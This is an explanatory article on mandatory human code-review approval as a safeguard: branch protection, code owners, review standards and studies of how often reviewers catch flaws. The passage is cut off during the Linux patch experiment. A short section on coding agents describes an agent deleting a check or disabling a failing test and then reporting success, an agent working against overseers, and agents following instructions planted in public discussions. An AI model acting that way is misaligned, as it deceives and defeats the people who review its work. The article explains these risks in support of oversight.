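# Human approval in code review as a safeguard over automated changes

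## What a required code-review approval is and what it guards against

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Many software projects require this review, and the platform that holds the code will not accept a change until a designated person has approved it. The rule began among human programmers, but companies now also rely on it to have a human decide whether AI-written code goes into the product.

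### From an edit to a release

An imaginary photo-sharing service rejects uploads larger than 10 megabytes. After users complain, a developer decides to raise the limit to 20. The code is in a repository, which stores the project's files and the history of their changes. A version control system, usually Git, records that history as a series of snapshots, called commits in Git. A branch is a named line of development that advances with each new commit, and the team releases its product from one branch, usually named "main". The developer starts a separate branch, changes one number in one file and commits the result there. Users still have the 10-megabyte limit because the change is not on main.

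Next the developer opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the codebase for discussion and approval before it becomes part of the main code. Reviewers mainly read its diff, which shows the lines added and removed. In this case, one line replaces another. The diff leaves out nearly all of the program, so a reviewer who wonders whether the thumbnail generator can handle a 20-megabyte picture has to look elsewhere in the code. Engineers at Google point out that reviewers cannot always keep track of such context, because judging one function may require knowing every place in the program that passes data to it.

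Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), the tests and checks that run automatically on each proposed change. One test might upload a 15-megabyte file and confirm that the service accepts it. CI covers only what someone thought to test.

Then a colleague reviews the change. On GitHub, which hosts many of the world's repositories, the reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes, according to the company's guide *Pull request reviews*. The author answers the comments and uploads a new version, and the author and reviewer may repeat this several times. Google's procedure is similar. According to Abseil, a Google open-source project that hosts the company's book on software engineering, the reviewer ends by marking the change "looks good to me", and by default one such mark is enough.

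Anyone who can read a repository on GitHub may comment, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, only people with write permission can give the approvals that a merge needs. In an open-source project these are typically the maintainers, who have authority to accept changes. A project can also name code owners, people or teams listed in a file as responsible for certain paths, and require their approval for changes there. *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives expertise as the reason, since someone with general write access may know nothing about the files in question.

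Merging makes a proposed change part of a branch, in this case main. When an approval is required, the platform blocks the merge until a reviewer gives it. A branch with rules like this is called a protected branch. If the developer changes the code after a colleague has approved it, the approval becomes stale because it applies to an earlier version. Google's *Security Recommendations* for open-source projects include dismissing stale approvals so that nobody merges unreviewed code.

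After a change is merged, an automated system builds the program from the merged code, tests it and deploys it (installs it where users will reach it). In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on security and reliability, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues warn that controls on the source code have limited effect if an attacker can deploy directly to the running system. Google therefore uses an internal enforcement check, described in its *Binary Authorization for Borg*, to ensure that reviewers have approved production software before it runs.

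### What review is for

Teams adopted code review for other reasons besides keeping attackers out. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft. Their main motive for review was finding defects, but they also valued it for spreading knowledge of the code, keeping the team aware of each other's work and producing better solutions. One senior developer added that it makes people less protective of their own code. What people expect most from review depends on who is reviewing whom. *Modern code review*, Reid's notes on a study of Google's practice, lists education and accident prevention as the expectations between ordinary teammates, and gatekeeping as the expectation between different teams.

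Review also assigns responsibility. An approval records the reviewer's name beside the author's, so colleagues know whom to ask if the change causes a failure. Being named gives the reviewer some reason to read carefully.

The remaining purpose is to prevent unauthorised change. Spradlin and colleagues class code review as a form of multi-party authorization, in which no individual has the privilege to submit changes alone. An older name for the idea is separation of duties, the principle that the person who makes a change must not be the only one who authorises it. Similarly, the top level of SLSA's *Source*, part of an open standard for securing how organisations produce software, requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch, so that no single person can subvert what the organisation intends.

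Of these purposes, only the last is entirely about security. Finding defects is partly about security, since some defects are vulnerabilities. For example, a service that doesn't check the size of uploads lets anyone fill its disks. Responsibility helps investigators afterwards and may deter an employee, but it does little to deter a thief using the employee's account. Shared knowledge and consistent style are worth having, but they hinder an attacker only indirectly, by making odd code easier to spot.

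A team's code reviews can be useful and still be a weak safeguard. Optional reviews, or reviews held a week after the merge, can work well for sharing knowledge. As a security control, review has to be mandatory and happen before the merge, because, as Spradlin and colleagues observe, an adversary who can opt out of it will not be deterred. A colleague who reviews for quality assumes good faith and checks whether the change works as described, while someone reviewing for security also has to check what else it does.

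### Where the harm comes from

The most ordinary source of a bad change is an honest mistake. The developer types 200 instead of 20, or moves the size check so that some uploads bypass it. The author and reviewer both want the code to be correct, and the author will answer questions truthfully. Spradlin and colleagues combine review with automated tests for this case, and judge that the combination significantly reduces the chance of error.

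A stolen account is harder to guard against, because the platform cannot tell the thief from the developer. When approval is required, the thief still needs somebody else to agree before a change enters the main code. This protection fails if the attacker controls two accounts with the necessary rights. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a catalogue of ways to attack software production, describes a less obvious version, in which one person controls both a personal account and a bot that has permission to review, and so can propose a change under one identity and approve it under the other.

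A malicious insider has legitimate access, knows the code, and probably knows which colleagues review changes carefully. Review makes an attack harder because the harmful change has to look acceptable to someone else who knows the code. It gives no protection when two insiders collude.

Open-source projects also face malicious outside contributors, because they invite proposals from strangers. A stranger can't merge code, so the maintainer's approval is the only decision that controls whether the stranger's code enters the project. For an insider, that approval follows an earlier decision to hire and trust the person. A malicious outsider may also earn trust through useful work and receive a maintainer's rights, becoming a malicious insider.

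The newest source is the coding agent, an AI system that edits code, runs commands and opens pull requests with little step-by-step direction. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents warns that their code may appear valid without being correct, may miss what the developer intended and may contain vulnerabilities. An agent can also pursue its task by harmful means, even when no one intends harm. For example, an agent told to stop uploads from failing might delete the size check or disable the failing test, then report success. In worse cases, the agent works against the people who could stop it from getting the result, as one did in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute.

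Agents can also act on malicious instructions from other people. Someone with no rights in a project may still be able to post in its public discussions, which an agent later reads as part of its task. GitHub's agent filters out hidden characters because they could conceal harmful instructions from people reading the same page.

### Why human sign-off passed to automated changes

Part of the explanation is convenience, since teams needed no new procedure. Pull requests already let work wait without touching the main code, and an agent can open one as easily as a person can. GitHub confines its agent to a single branch and does not let it push directly to the default one. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit on the same agent, describes a similar division of labour, in which the agent prepares changes on a branch and a person decides what to do with them. Microsoft's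 *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* advises reviewing the output as carefully as code from any team member.

Separation of duties is a better reason to require another person's approval. If a developer could ask an agent for code and then approve it, one person could again change the product alone. On GitHub, the agent's commits name the person who set the task as co-author. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve.

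SLSA's threat catalogue recommends that two people, not counting the robot, review even robot-authored changes. But SLSA also lets an organisation grant a standing exception to a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and a codebase that no one can influence unilaterally. A narrow updating tool can plausibly meet that test, but a coding agent fits it badly because one developer's plain-language instructions shape the result as much as the agent's own program does.

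GitHub warns of overreliance, in which users accept incorrect AI output largely because its mistakes are hard to detect. This is a further reason to require careful human review, but it is equally a reason to doubt how much the reviewer will find.

When one person writes a change and another approves it, presumably two people have understood it by the time it merges, but when an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. The reviewer also has no human author to ask about a puzzling line, although GitHub links each of its own agent's commits to a log of the session that produced it.

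A required approval can now come from an AI reviewer instead of a human. An AI reviewer is a system that comments on a proposed change and, where the project allows it, approves it. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number, though the setting is off by default. In its application card, GitHub still advises customers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not to replace them.

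### The five links

For a human approval to stop a harmful change, five things have to go right in turn.

1. The change must reach the gate. An administrator may switch the rule off, push code straight to the main branch and switch the rule on again.
2. A person must read it. The reviewer may give a routine approval, one with little or no examination of the change behind it.
3. The reader must notice the harm. A dangerous line may look innocent in the diff, or the diff may show nothing a person can interpret, as when somebody has altered an image file.
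4. The reader must be willing to refuse. A reviewer with real doubts may approve anyway because the author insists or a deadline is close.
5. The refusal must hold. The author may find a more obliging approver, or somebody with higher authority may override the objection.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a harmful change reaches the gate, *p*₂ the probability that a person reads it once it is there, and so on, each conditional on the links before it. The probability that the approval stops the change is then

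*P*(stopped) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

With an invented value of 0.9 for every link, the product is about 0.59. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty changes that a reviewer or check detects before the merge. For a human reviewer, it corresponds to the second and third links. A reviewer who spots the harm but then gives way has caught the change without stopping it. An experiment that gives people code and tells them to look for flaws more or less fixes *p*₂ at 1 and measures only *p*₃, so it will overstate the catch rate of any team whose reviewers do not always read the changes.

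These probabilities also depend on whether the harm is accidental, like a typing error, or deliberate. An attacker can exploit weaknesses in the review process by choosing a tired reviewer or burying one bad line in a very large change, and a capable agent might do the same.

Platform rules apply mostly to the first and last links. For the third, SLSA only requires the platform to display text changes in a form people can read. Its threat catalogue marks three dangers as "not currently addressed": a reviewer who approves blindly, a reviewer whom the author tricks, and two trusted people who collude. The catalogue's list of ways to make review ineffective does not include a reviewer who sees the harm but yields to pressure.

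## How a repository enforces approval before a merge

When someone tries to merge a pull request, the platform checks it against the rules an administrator has set for the target branch. These rules use facts that software can verify, such as which files changed, who approved the change and whether the tests passed. The details differ between platforms, and GitHub documents its own thoroughly.

### From the target branch to the merge

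GitHub first checks which branch the pull request would change. A rule can cover a single branch, all branches, or those that match a pattern, such as every branch with "release" in its name. In the older system, called branch protection rules, only one rule applies to a branch at a time, and GitHub warns that it can be difficult to know which one when several match. In the newer system, called rulesets, several can apply at once, and anyone who can read the repository can see them. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a rule that requires a pull request does not necessarily require an approval, so an administrator also has to set the number of approvals.

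Next come the changed files and their code owners. Suppose the photo-sharing service decides to allow 20-megabyte uploads only for paying customers. The developer, Sam, edits one file in the `uploads` folder and one in the `billing` folder. The rule for main requires one approval, approval from code owners and a passing test run. The repository contains this code-owners file:

```
*            @lena
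/uploads/    @omar @priya
/billing/    @tom
/.github/    @lena
```

Each line gives a path and the people responsible for it. The asterisk matches every file, but when several lines match, the last one takes precedence, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. Omar and Priya own the upload file, and Tom owns the billing file. Lena's line comes first and matches both files, but she owns neither. If somebody moved her line to the bottom, she would own every file and the other lines would have no effect. GitLab, a competing platform, also gives later rules precedence, and its *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file* describes optional named sections for grouping rules.

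When Sam opens the pull request, GitHub asks Omar, Priya and Tom to review it. Suppose Lena approves it first. She has write permission, so her approval meets the required number of one, but the merge stays blocked because no owner has approved either file. Omar then approves, which is enough for the upload file because GitHub requires approval from only one of the owners listed on a line. Tom still has to approve the billing file. The required number is therefore only a minimum, and this change needs at least two approvals. Sam cannot supply any of them because GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

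Sam also can't avoid Tom's approval by deleting the billing line in the same pull request. GitHub reads the code-owners file from the branch that would receive the change, so the version on main applies until the merge. An earlier pull request could still have removed the line, so GitHub advises giving the file its own owner. The last line of the example does that if the file is in the `.github` folder.

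Mistakes in the file can weaken the rule without blocking anything. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the person named does not exist or lacks write permission. If Tom leaves the company and loses access, his line presumably stops protecting the billing code. Naming a team instead of one person makes this failure less likely, and GitHub highlights errors when someone views the file.

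GitHub then checks the results of continuous integration. A required check must finish as successful, skipped or neutral, so a check that never ran can still satisfy the rule. By default, anyone with write permission can set a check's result, but an administrator can require it to come from a particular app, such as the company's test service. Once a project requires checks, the default setting also requires the branch to be up to date with main, so the tests run on Sam's change together with everyone else's latest work. Rulesets can add a security scan, and GitHub then blocks the merge if the scan finds a sufficiently severe problem, is still running or was never set up.

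A team can also have GitHub merge a pull request automatically once it meets all the conditions. In that case Tom's approval may be the last step before the change enters main, with nobody looking at it again.

### What happens after a new commit

Omar and Tom have approved and the tests have passed. Before merging, Sam finds a rounding error and pushes a new commit that changes the upload file. The approvals are now stale, but whether this blocks the merge depends on two optional settings. One dismisses stale approvals, and the other requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it.

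| Event | Neither setting | Approval of the last push only | Dismissal of stale approvals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and Tom have approved | Sam can merge | Sam can merge | Sam can merge |
| Sam pushes a new commit and the tests pass again | Sam can merge | Blocked until someone else approves | Blocked, with both approvals cancelled |
| Priya approves the new version | Sam can merge | Sam can merge | Blocked until Tom approves again |

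Dismissal keeps an approval tied to the code the reviewer saw. GitHub records the state of the diff when a reviewer approves and cancels the approval if the diff later changes. Tom has to approve again even though his billing file has not changed. An approval can also lapse without any action by Sam, for instance when a colleague merges a related pull request into main. One reason to accept this nuisance, according to OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, is that an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge.

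Requiring approval of the last push takes less of the reviewers' time than dismissing earlier approvals. Omar's and Tom's approvals remain, and one other authorised person has to review the latest version. GitHub describes the setting as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissal to teams worried that someone will add unapproved content to an approved pull request.

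The last-push setting also covers a case that dismissal does not. Suppose Sam opens a pull request that changes only the upload code, and Omar pushes his own commit to Sam's branch and then approves the result. Omar's approval counts because he is not the pull request's author, so nobody else has to approve his lines. With the last-push setting on, another person must approve them. The two settings therefore work better together, and some organisations require both. The UK Health Security Agency's policy, *Branch protection rules*, makes them compulsory in rulesets, along with at least one approval.

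In a very busy repository, re-approval can become impractical. SLSA gives the example of a team that tries to merge 60 changes an hour, which would leave reviewers about a minute to read each new diff before main changed again and the diff went stale. SLSA suggests using a "merge train", a buffer branch that collects approved changes and then merges into main as a group. Because nobody approves the exact combination in advance, the platform has to certify that the result contains the approved changes in order, with nothing added or removed.

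### Who can override the rule

By default, GitHub's branch protection rules do not bind administrators. If Lena is one, she can merge Sam's change with no approval. Custom roles can carry the same exemption. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" removes these exemptions, and Google advises its open-source projects to enforce branch protection for administrators. The setting guards against an administrator skipping review in a hurry, and makes a stolen administrator account less immediately useful. Rulesets handle exemptions through a bypass list, which can name roles, teams or apps. An app on that list can change main without a person's approval, so judging a ruleset's strength requires reading the list.

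Binding administrators to a rule doesn't stop them from editing it. Under the SLSA source track, the part of the standard that deals with source code, an organisation that claims to enforce a control must show that it has done so continuously since a particular revision, meaning a snapshot of the code. If an administrator turns off required approval for an hour and somebody adds a revision to main in that time, the continuity is broken, and the organisation has to restart its claim from a later revision. The unreviewed change may still take effect, but people who check the record of enforcement can find the lapse.

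Refusals can also be overridden. A reviewer who opposes a pull request can choose "Request changes", and GitHub then blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. (GitHub's guide to the older rules describes this only for reviewers who are administrators, while its guide to rulesets describes it for any reviewer.) Reviewers go on holiday or leave, so there has to be a way to clear an abandoned objection. By default, if the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review, including Sam in the example. An administrator can limit dismissal to particular people or teams. This limit matters most for the last of the five links, because a refusal offers little protection if the author can remove it.

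### Required reviews by named teams

A code-owners file is a rather loose way to require expert approval, since any one owner on a line can approve for everyone listed there. The company could not use the file to require that two billing specialists approve every billing change.

In November 2025 GitHub added a rule that lets an administrator require a set number of approvals from a particular team before changes to specified files can be merged. The example in GitHub's announcement requires two approvals from one team for changes to workflow files, which control what the project's automation does. A rule can name up to 15 teams and require between zero and ten approvals from each. If the number is zero, the team is added to the pull request so that its members see the change, but they don't have to approve it.

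The new rule is set in the ruleset, so an organisation can apply it to many repositories at once, whereas each code-owners file assigns owners for a single branch. GitHub intends the rule to supplement code-owners files, not replace them. A code-owners file can name individuals, but the new rule accepts only teams and is unavailable in repositories owned by a personal account.

It is unclear how much either form of expert review adds to security. OpenSSF rates a lack of required code-owner review as a low-severity problem. That rating seems reasonable for a small project, where everyone with write permission may know all the code, but less so for a company with hundreds of developers.

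### What the standards ask for

Many organisations turn on required approval because a customer or an auditor expects them to follow a standard. Standards differ on whether a second person is necessary. None of the four below depends on a particular platform.

SLSA is the most specific about source code. SLSA (2025) introduced a source track with four levels in version 1.2 of its specification, released that November. SLSA's *Current activities* lists drafts for build environments and dependencies but no newer source track. Level 1 requires a version control system, and Level 2 adds a reliable history with evidence of who changed what. At Level 3, the platform must enforce whatever technical controls the organisation has chosen. Only Level 4 requires two-party review, so a project with a single maintainer can reach Level 3.

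That placement settled a dispute. SLSA (2025) reported in April, after a working meeting on the draft, that two-party review was controversial among its contributors and that they had earlier postponed it because they could not agree. Two-party review was the strongest control available against many of the threats to source code, and one of the first that large companies enable. But small projects can find it very hard to adopt, and someone who maintains a project alone has nobody to ask for a review. Google similarly notes that its recommendations may not suit projects with only one primary contributor.

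Level 4 is stricter than one required approval on GitHub. It requires two trusted persons, who can be the author and a reviewer or two reviewers. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If Sam wrote the change and is a trusted employee, Omar's approval is enough. If the author is a stranger, Omar is the only trusted person involved, and the project needs another trusted reviewer. The approvals must also cover the final revision, including anything the author added during the review. They apply only to a specific repository and branch, so code approved for one branch generally needs another review before it enters a different one.

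SLSA requires two people to agree to a change, but only recommends that their reviews cover the security-relevant properties of the code. The April meeting suggested that focus to reduce the work, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to argue about variable names. SLSA also describes optional controls for projects that want stricter review. One requires approval from an expert in every part of the code that changed. Another, intended for repositories with the highest security needs, cancels all approvals after any modification and requires every reviewer to approve again.

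*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a general catalogue of safeguards. Each organisation fills in details such as which systems a safeguard covers. One of the two entries relevant to merges calls for an automated mechanism that prohibits changes until the designated approvals arrive, and that flags proposals nobody has approved or rejected within a set time. A protected branch does the first of these. The approval doesn't have to involve a second person, because the organisation decides whose approvals count.

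The other entry, CM-5(4), covers dual authorization, also called two-person control, which requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement any change to the selected components. NIST expects both to have the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and holds both accountable for it. It also suggests rotating the duty to other people to reduce the risk of collusion. GitHub can check that Omar has write permission, but whoever granted that permission has to judge his competence. NIST's August 2025 update does not list this entry among its changes.

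PCI DSS, the security standard of the payment card industry, is narrower. It applies to organisations that handle card data, so it might cover the photo service's billing code. When such an organisation manually reviews its own software before release, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. SOC 2, an auditing framework that many software suppliers use to reassure customers, is looser. Its criterion CC8.1 calls for an organisation to authorise, test and approve changes, among other steps, but does not prescribe two-person review. A company may choose to meet the criterion by requiring approval. The auditor then checks whether the company followed its own procedure, so two companies with quite different rules for merging can both satisfy CC8.1.

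### What the rule cannot establish

GitHub can record that a reviewer's account approved a particular diff at a particular time. The record does not show whether the reviewer read the diff, and SLSA does not address blind approval either. SLSA's 2023 draft *Source integrity threats* described two trusted persons as a "proxy" for the software producer's intent. That is a sensible way to read any approval rule. The organisation wants to know that it meant to make the change, but it cannot measure intent, so it counts approvals.

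The rule also can't show that two accounts belong to two people, or that no coding agent is working through Omar's account. SLSA makes the producer responsible for ensuring that nobody controls or influences more than one account with review rights. The producer therefore has to track, outside the merge check, who can approve changes, including through automated accounts. The merge check can then use the results.

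Even a careful reviewer may not see everything that enters main, because reviewers usually read the net difference between the proposed branch and main. If Sam adds a file in one commit and removes it in the next, the file does not appear in that diff. An ordinary merge still brings both commits into main's history, and anyone who copies the repository receives them. To prevent this, SLSA recommends "squash" merging, which combines the reviewed changes into one new commit and keeps the intermediate commits out of main.

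A required approval controls only what enters a branch. Somebody can still build the released package from another branch or alter it afterwards. In the 2024 backdoor of xz, a widely used compression library, part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public repository. SLSA covers checks on the package separately, in its build track. The build system produces a signed record, called provenance, of the source and steps used to build a package. Before accepting the package, a verifier compares this record with what the project is supposed to use, and rejects a package built from an unprotected experimental branch, for example. It also rejects a package whose digital fingerprint differs from the one in the record.

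## How often reviewers catch flaws and planted faults

A required approval stops a harmful change only if the reviewer notices the harm. Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice flaws by asking developers to review code with known flaws. In two experiments with about 150 participants each, the share of reviewers who caught a given flaw ranged from 3% to 68%, depending on the flaw and on what the reviewers thought they were looking for.

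### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security problems by reading the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience did not necessarily do better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their success may partly reflect a greater willingness to report problems.

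Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied flaws that take little expertise to spot. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told participants the study was about code review and did not mention security. They randomly assigned each participant one of two versions of the code. In one, the program put text from the user straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, where an attacker types text that the database treats as part of the command. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting the user's input, but only SQL injection is a well-known attack.

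Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, while 14 of the 66 who received the unchecked number (21%) found that flaw. Reviewers were therefore about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe them as seven times more likely, but that figure is the ratio of the odds (52 to 28 for the SQL injection and 14 to 52 for the unchecked number). Both versions also contained a bug unrelated to security, which 76 of the 146 participants found.

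The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number. Sixty people never found the vulnerability in their code, which for 45 of them was the unchecked number. Eight of those 45 mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

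This part of the experiment had no comparison group that read the code a second time without a warning, so a second reading alone might explain some of the improvement. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided this problem by assigning the instructions at random before a single review. Their 150 participants read 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. One group simply reviewed the code. The other three heard that the researchers were interested in security, and two of those also received a checklist.

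| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Nobody in the first group found both flaws, and 25 of the 33 found neither. Counting both flaws together, the first group made 8 of 66 possible discoveries and the others 127 of 234, about four and a half times the rate. Instructions were assigned at random, so the instruction to look for security very probably caused the difference. The paper reports the effect as an odds ratio of eight.

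The checklists made no significant difference, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. About a third of the reviewers who used the tailored list still missed the weak algorithm, even though the researchers knew what was wrong with the code when they wrote the list. Each group had about 40 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, and 32 of the 76 people who had a checklist said that it helped. Still, the result counts against the idea that a good checklist will enable an ordinary reviewer to find security flaws as well as a specialist does. Two security engineers who tried out the material beforehand, one with five years' experience and one with two, each found both flaws.

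Braz and colleagues review earlier research that found a similar effect on people writing code. In experiments with 40 computer science students, none of those whose task didn't mention security stored passwords securely, while twelve of those required to produce a secure solution achieved at least some protection. Both when writing and when reviewing code, people often didn't apply all they knew about security until someone asked them to.

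These catch rates do not carry over directly to a company's own reviewers, and it is hard to know whether they are too high or too low. The researchers excluded people who had barely engaged with the task, so the rates leave out routine approvals. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually diligent. But the participants were reading a stranger's code with nothing at stake, and Braz and colleagues suggest that developers may pay closer attention in their own projects.

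### Why reviewers miss flaws

After the code review in the 2022 study, the researchers showed participants both flaws and asked why they had found or missed them. Among participants without security instructions, the most common reason given for missing the password in the log was concentrating on something else, such as the structure or readability of the code. The one person in that group who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. The most common reason given for missing the weak algorithm was a lack of knowledge or experience.

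People's explanations of their own mistakes are only a rough guide. The security instruction raised detection of both flaws by about 40 percentage points. If people missed the weak algorithm mainly because they lacked knowledge, the instruction should have helped much less there than with the log. Some people who thought they lacked the knowledge might have looked it up if they had been suspicious. One participant with a checklist did search the web during the review to see how strong MD5 was.

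The size of a change also matters, and the experiments with vulnerabilities used fairly small ones. Braz and colleagues caution that their results might differ for large changes, or for changes that address several issues at once, because these demand more of the reviewer's working memory. A more recent experiment by Singh and colleagues, reported by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, supports this concern. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, and varied the code's complexity and whether the label named a human or an AI author. Greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions, while the label had no statistically supported effect. Each decision concerned a single revision, though, so the experiment tested difficult code more than long diffs.

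A file's position in a long diff could also matter. A reviewer who starts at the top and tires will give the last file less attention than the first, and one who finds a serious problem early may send the change back without reading the rest. The experiments with vulnerabilities partly removed this effect by putting all the code on one page and making participants scroll through it before they could continue. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and those who had longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither time nor interruptions had a clear relation to finding the weak algorithm. The link between time and finding the password could run in either direction, since someone who finds a flaw also has to write a comment about it.

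Faults are hardest to see when their cause lies outside the diff. If the photo-sharing service's thumbnail generator cannot handle a 20-megabyte picture, Sam's change is dangerous even though the changed line itself is correct, and Omar can find the problem only in a file that Sam did not touch. Neither of the experiments by Braz and colleagues tested such faults, because the visible code was enough to reveal every flaw. Their catch rates therefore apply to faults that are comparatively easy to see.

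Lack of context also encourages reviewers to make favourable assumptions. One participant who missed the weak algorithm expected that another part of the software could configure it. Another assumed there would be a separate security assessment. In a real company either assumption might be true, and a reviewer who checked every such point would approve few changes. Rahman and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that reviewers rely on information such as the reasons for a change, its dependencies and its expected behaviour, and that missing information leads to confusion and delay. An author can supply some of this in the pull request description, but one who wants to hide a fault could use the description to mislead reviewers.

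### Evidence from working projects

Field studies avoid the artificial setting because reviewers are working on their own projects and are affected by the result. However, nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews dealt with defects less than developers' stated motives would suggest. Security takes up an even smaller share. Braz and colleagues report that a study by di Biase and colleagues of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, found that only about 1% of review comments concerned potential security flaws. This figure doesn't measure the share of flaws that reviewers catch. Most changes to a browser presumably contain no vulnerability, and one comment about a dangerous line can matter more than many about variable names. Still, the low figure fits the experimental finding that reviewers seldom think about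 security unless something prompts them.

Reviewers do find some vulnerabilities in practice, and Braz and colleagues cite one study of open-source projects in which reviewers identified common types. But they miss many, even where review is mandatory. Paul (2023), in *Improving The Effectiveness Of Peer Code Review In Identifying Security Defects*, points out that Chromium, Mozilla and Qt, a toolkit for building applications, all require review and still report a high number of vulnerabilities after release. These counts do not show that their reviewers are worse than others, because large projects like these attract many people looking for flaws.

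Other researchers have compared projects, or parts of projects, that review more with those that review less. Rahman and colleagues report that quality after release is associated with review coverage (how much of the changed code was reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers took part). Thompson and Wagner studied more than three thousand open-source projects and, according to Braz and colleagues, concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

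"Reduces" is a causal claim, which is hard to establish from comparisons like these. A team that reviews everything may also write better tests, hire more experienced developers and allow more time before a release, so its software might have fewer vulnerabilities even if the reviews achieved nothing. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as project size, but not easily for how careful the developers are.

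Bias can also make review look less effective than it is. Teams often give their riskiest code the most reviewers, so heavily reviewed files may have more vulnerabilities because they were riskier to begin with. A bias like this might explain why studies disagree about the number of reviewers. Braz and colleagues cite several studies in which software with more reviews and reviewers was more secure, and one study of Chromium that contradicts them. A project could settle the question by merging randomly chosen changes without review, but few maintainers would agree to that.

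In the experiments, reviewers found real flaws that would otherwise have remained in the code, which makes a causal reading of the field studies more believable. Review therefore probably prevents some vulnerabilities, but how many it prevents in a typical project is much less certain.

### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses so much, a natural response is to require two. Suppose that each reviewer catches a given flaw with probability *p* and that the reviewers are independent, so that one person's miss tells you nothing about whether the next person will miss it too. All *n* reviewers miss the flaw with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one of them catches it with probability

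*P*(caught) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As a hypothetical example, if *p* is 0.5 and reviewers miss flaws independently, two reviewers catch 75% of flaws and three catch 87.5%. But real reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed, the pair catches 60% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so the second reviewer adds 10 percentage points instead of 25.

This can happen even when the reviewers never speak to each other, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all flaws are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are obscure and each reviewer catches 10%. One reviewer then catches 50% overall. Two reviewers catch 99% of the obvious flaws and 19% of the obscure ones, or 59% overall. These numbers are also invented, but the gap between SQL injection and the unchecked number suggests that real flaws differ a lot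 in difficulty.

A reviewer who sees a colleague's approval on a pull request may read the change less carefully, and two people from the same team may share an assumption about how the rest of the program works. A second reviewer with different knowledge is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake. This is a reason to ask a security specialist, rather than another teammate, to review sensitive code.

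Telling reviewers what to look for sometimes helps more than adding another reviewer. Ordinary reviewers found the password in the log 3% of the time, and the formula gives about 6% for two of them working independently. When the researchers told people to look for security problems, 46% found it. That instruction takes almost no effort to give, but participants received it for only one review, and it may become less effective if it appears on every pull request for a year.

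### When the author means to do harm

Researchers planted the flaws in these experiments, but the flaws resembled common mistakes and nobody tried to disguise them. A malicious author can choose the kind of fault that reviewers are least likely to see. For such a fault, *p* may be close to zero, and extra reviewers then help very little. However, people tend to read a stranger's code more suspiciously than a colleague's, which works in the reviewer's favour.

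In the best-known test with deliberate faults, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send faulty patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in August 2020. A patch is a proposed change, usually sent by email. The developers did not know they were being tested. After the project caused an outcry, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, investigated and published a report in May 2021. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Lu, 2021), written by one of the researchers, quotes the report in full and confirms its findings with one addition.

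Four patches belonged to the study. Kernel developers rejected three of them:

- One repeated a bad change that had come up before, and maintainers quickly recognised it. The first reply arrived after seven hours.
- On another, a reviewer saw the mistake and suggested how to correct it. The first reply took less than five hours.
- The third waited six days for a reply, and the maintainer of the driver concerned found that it was incorrect.

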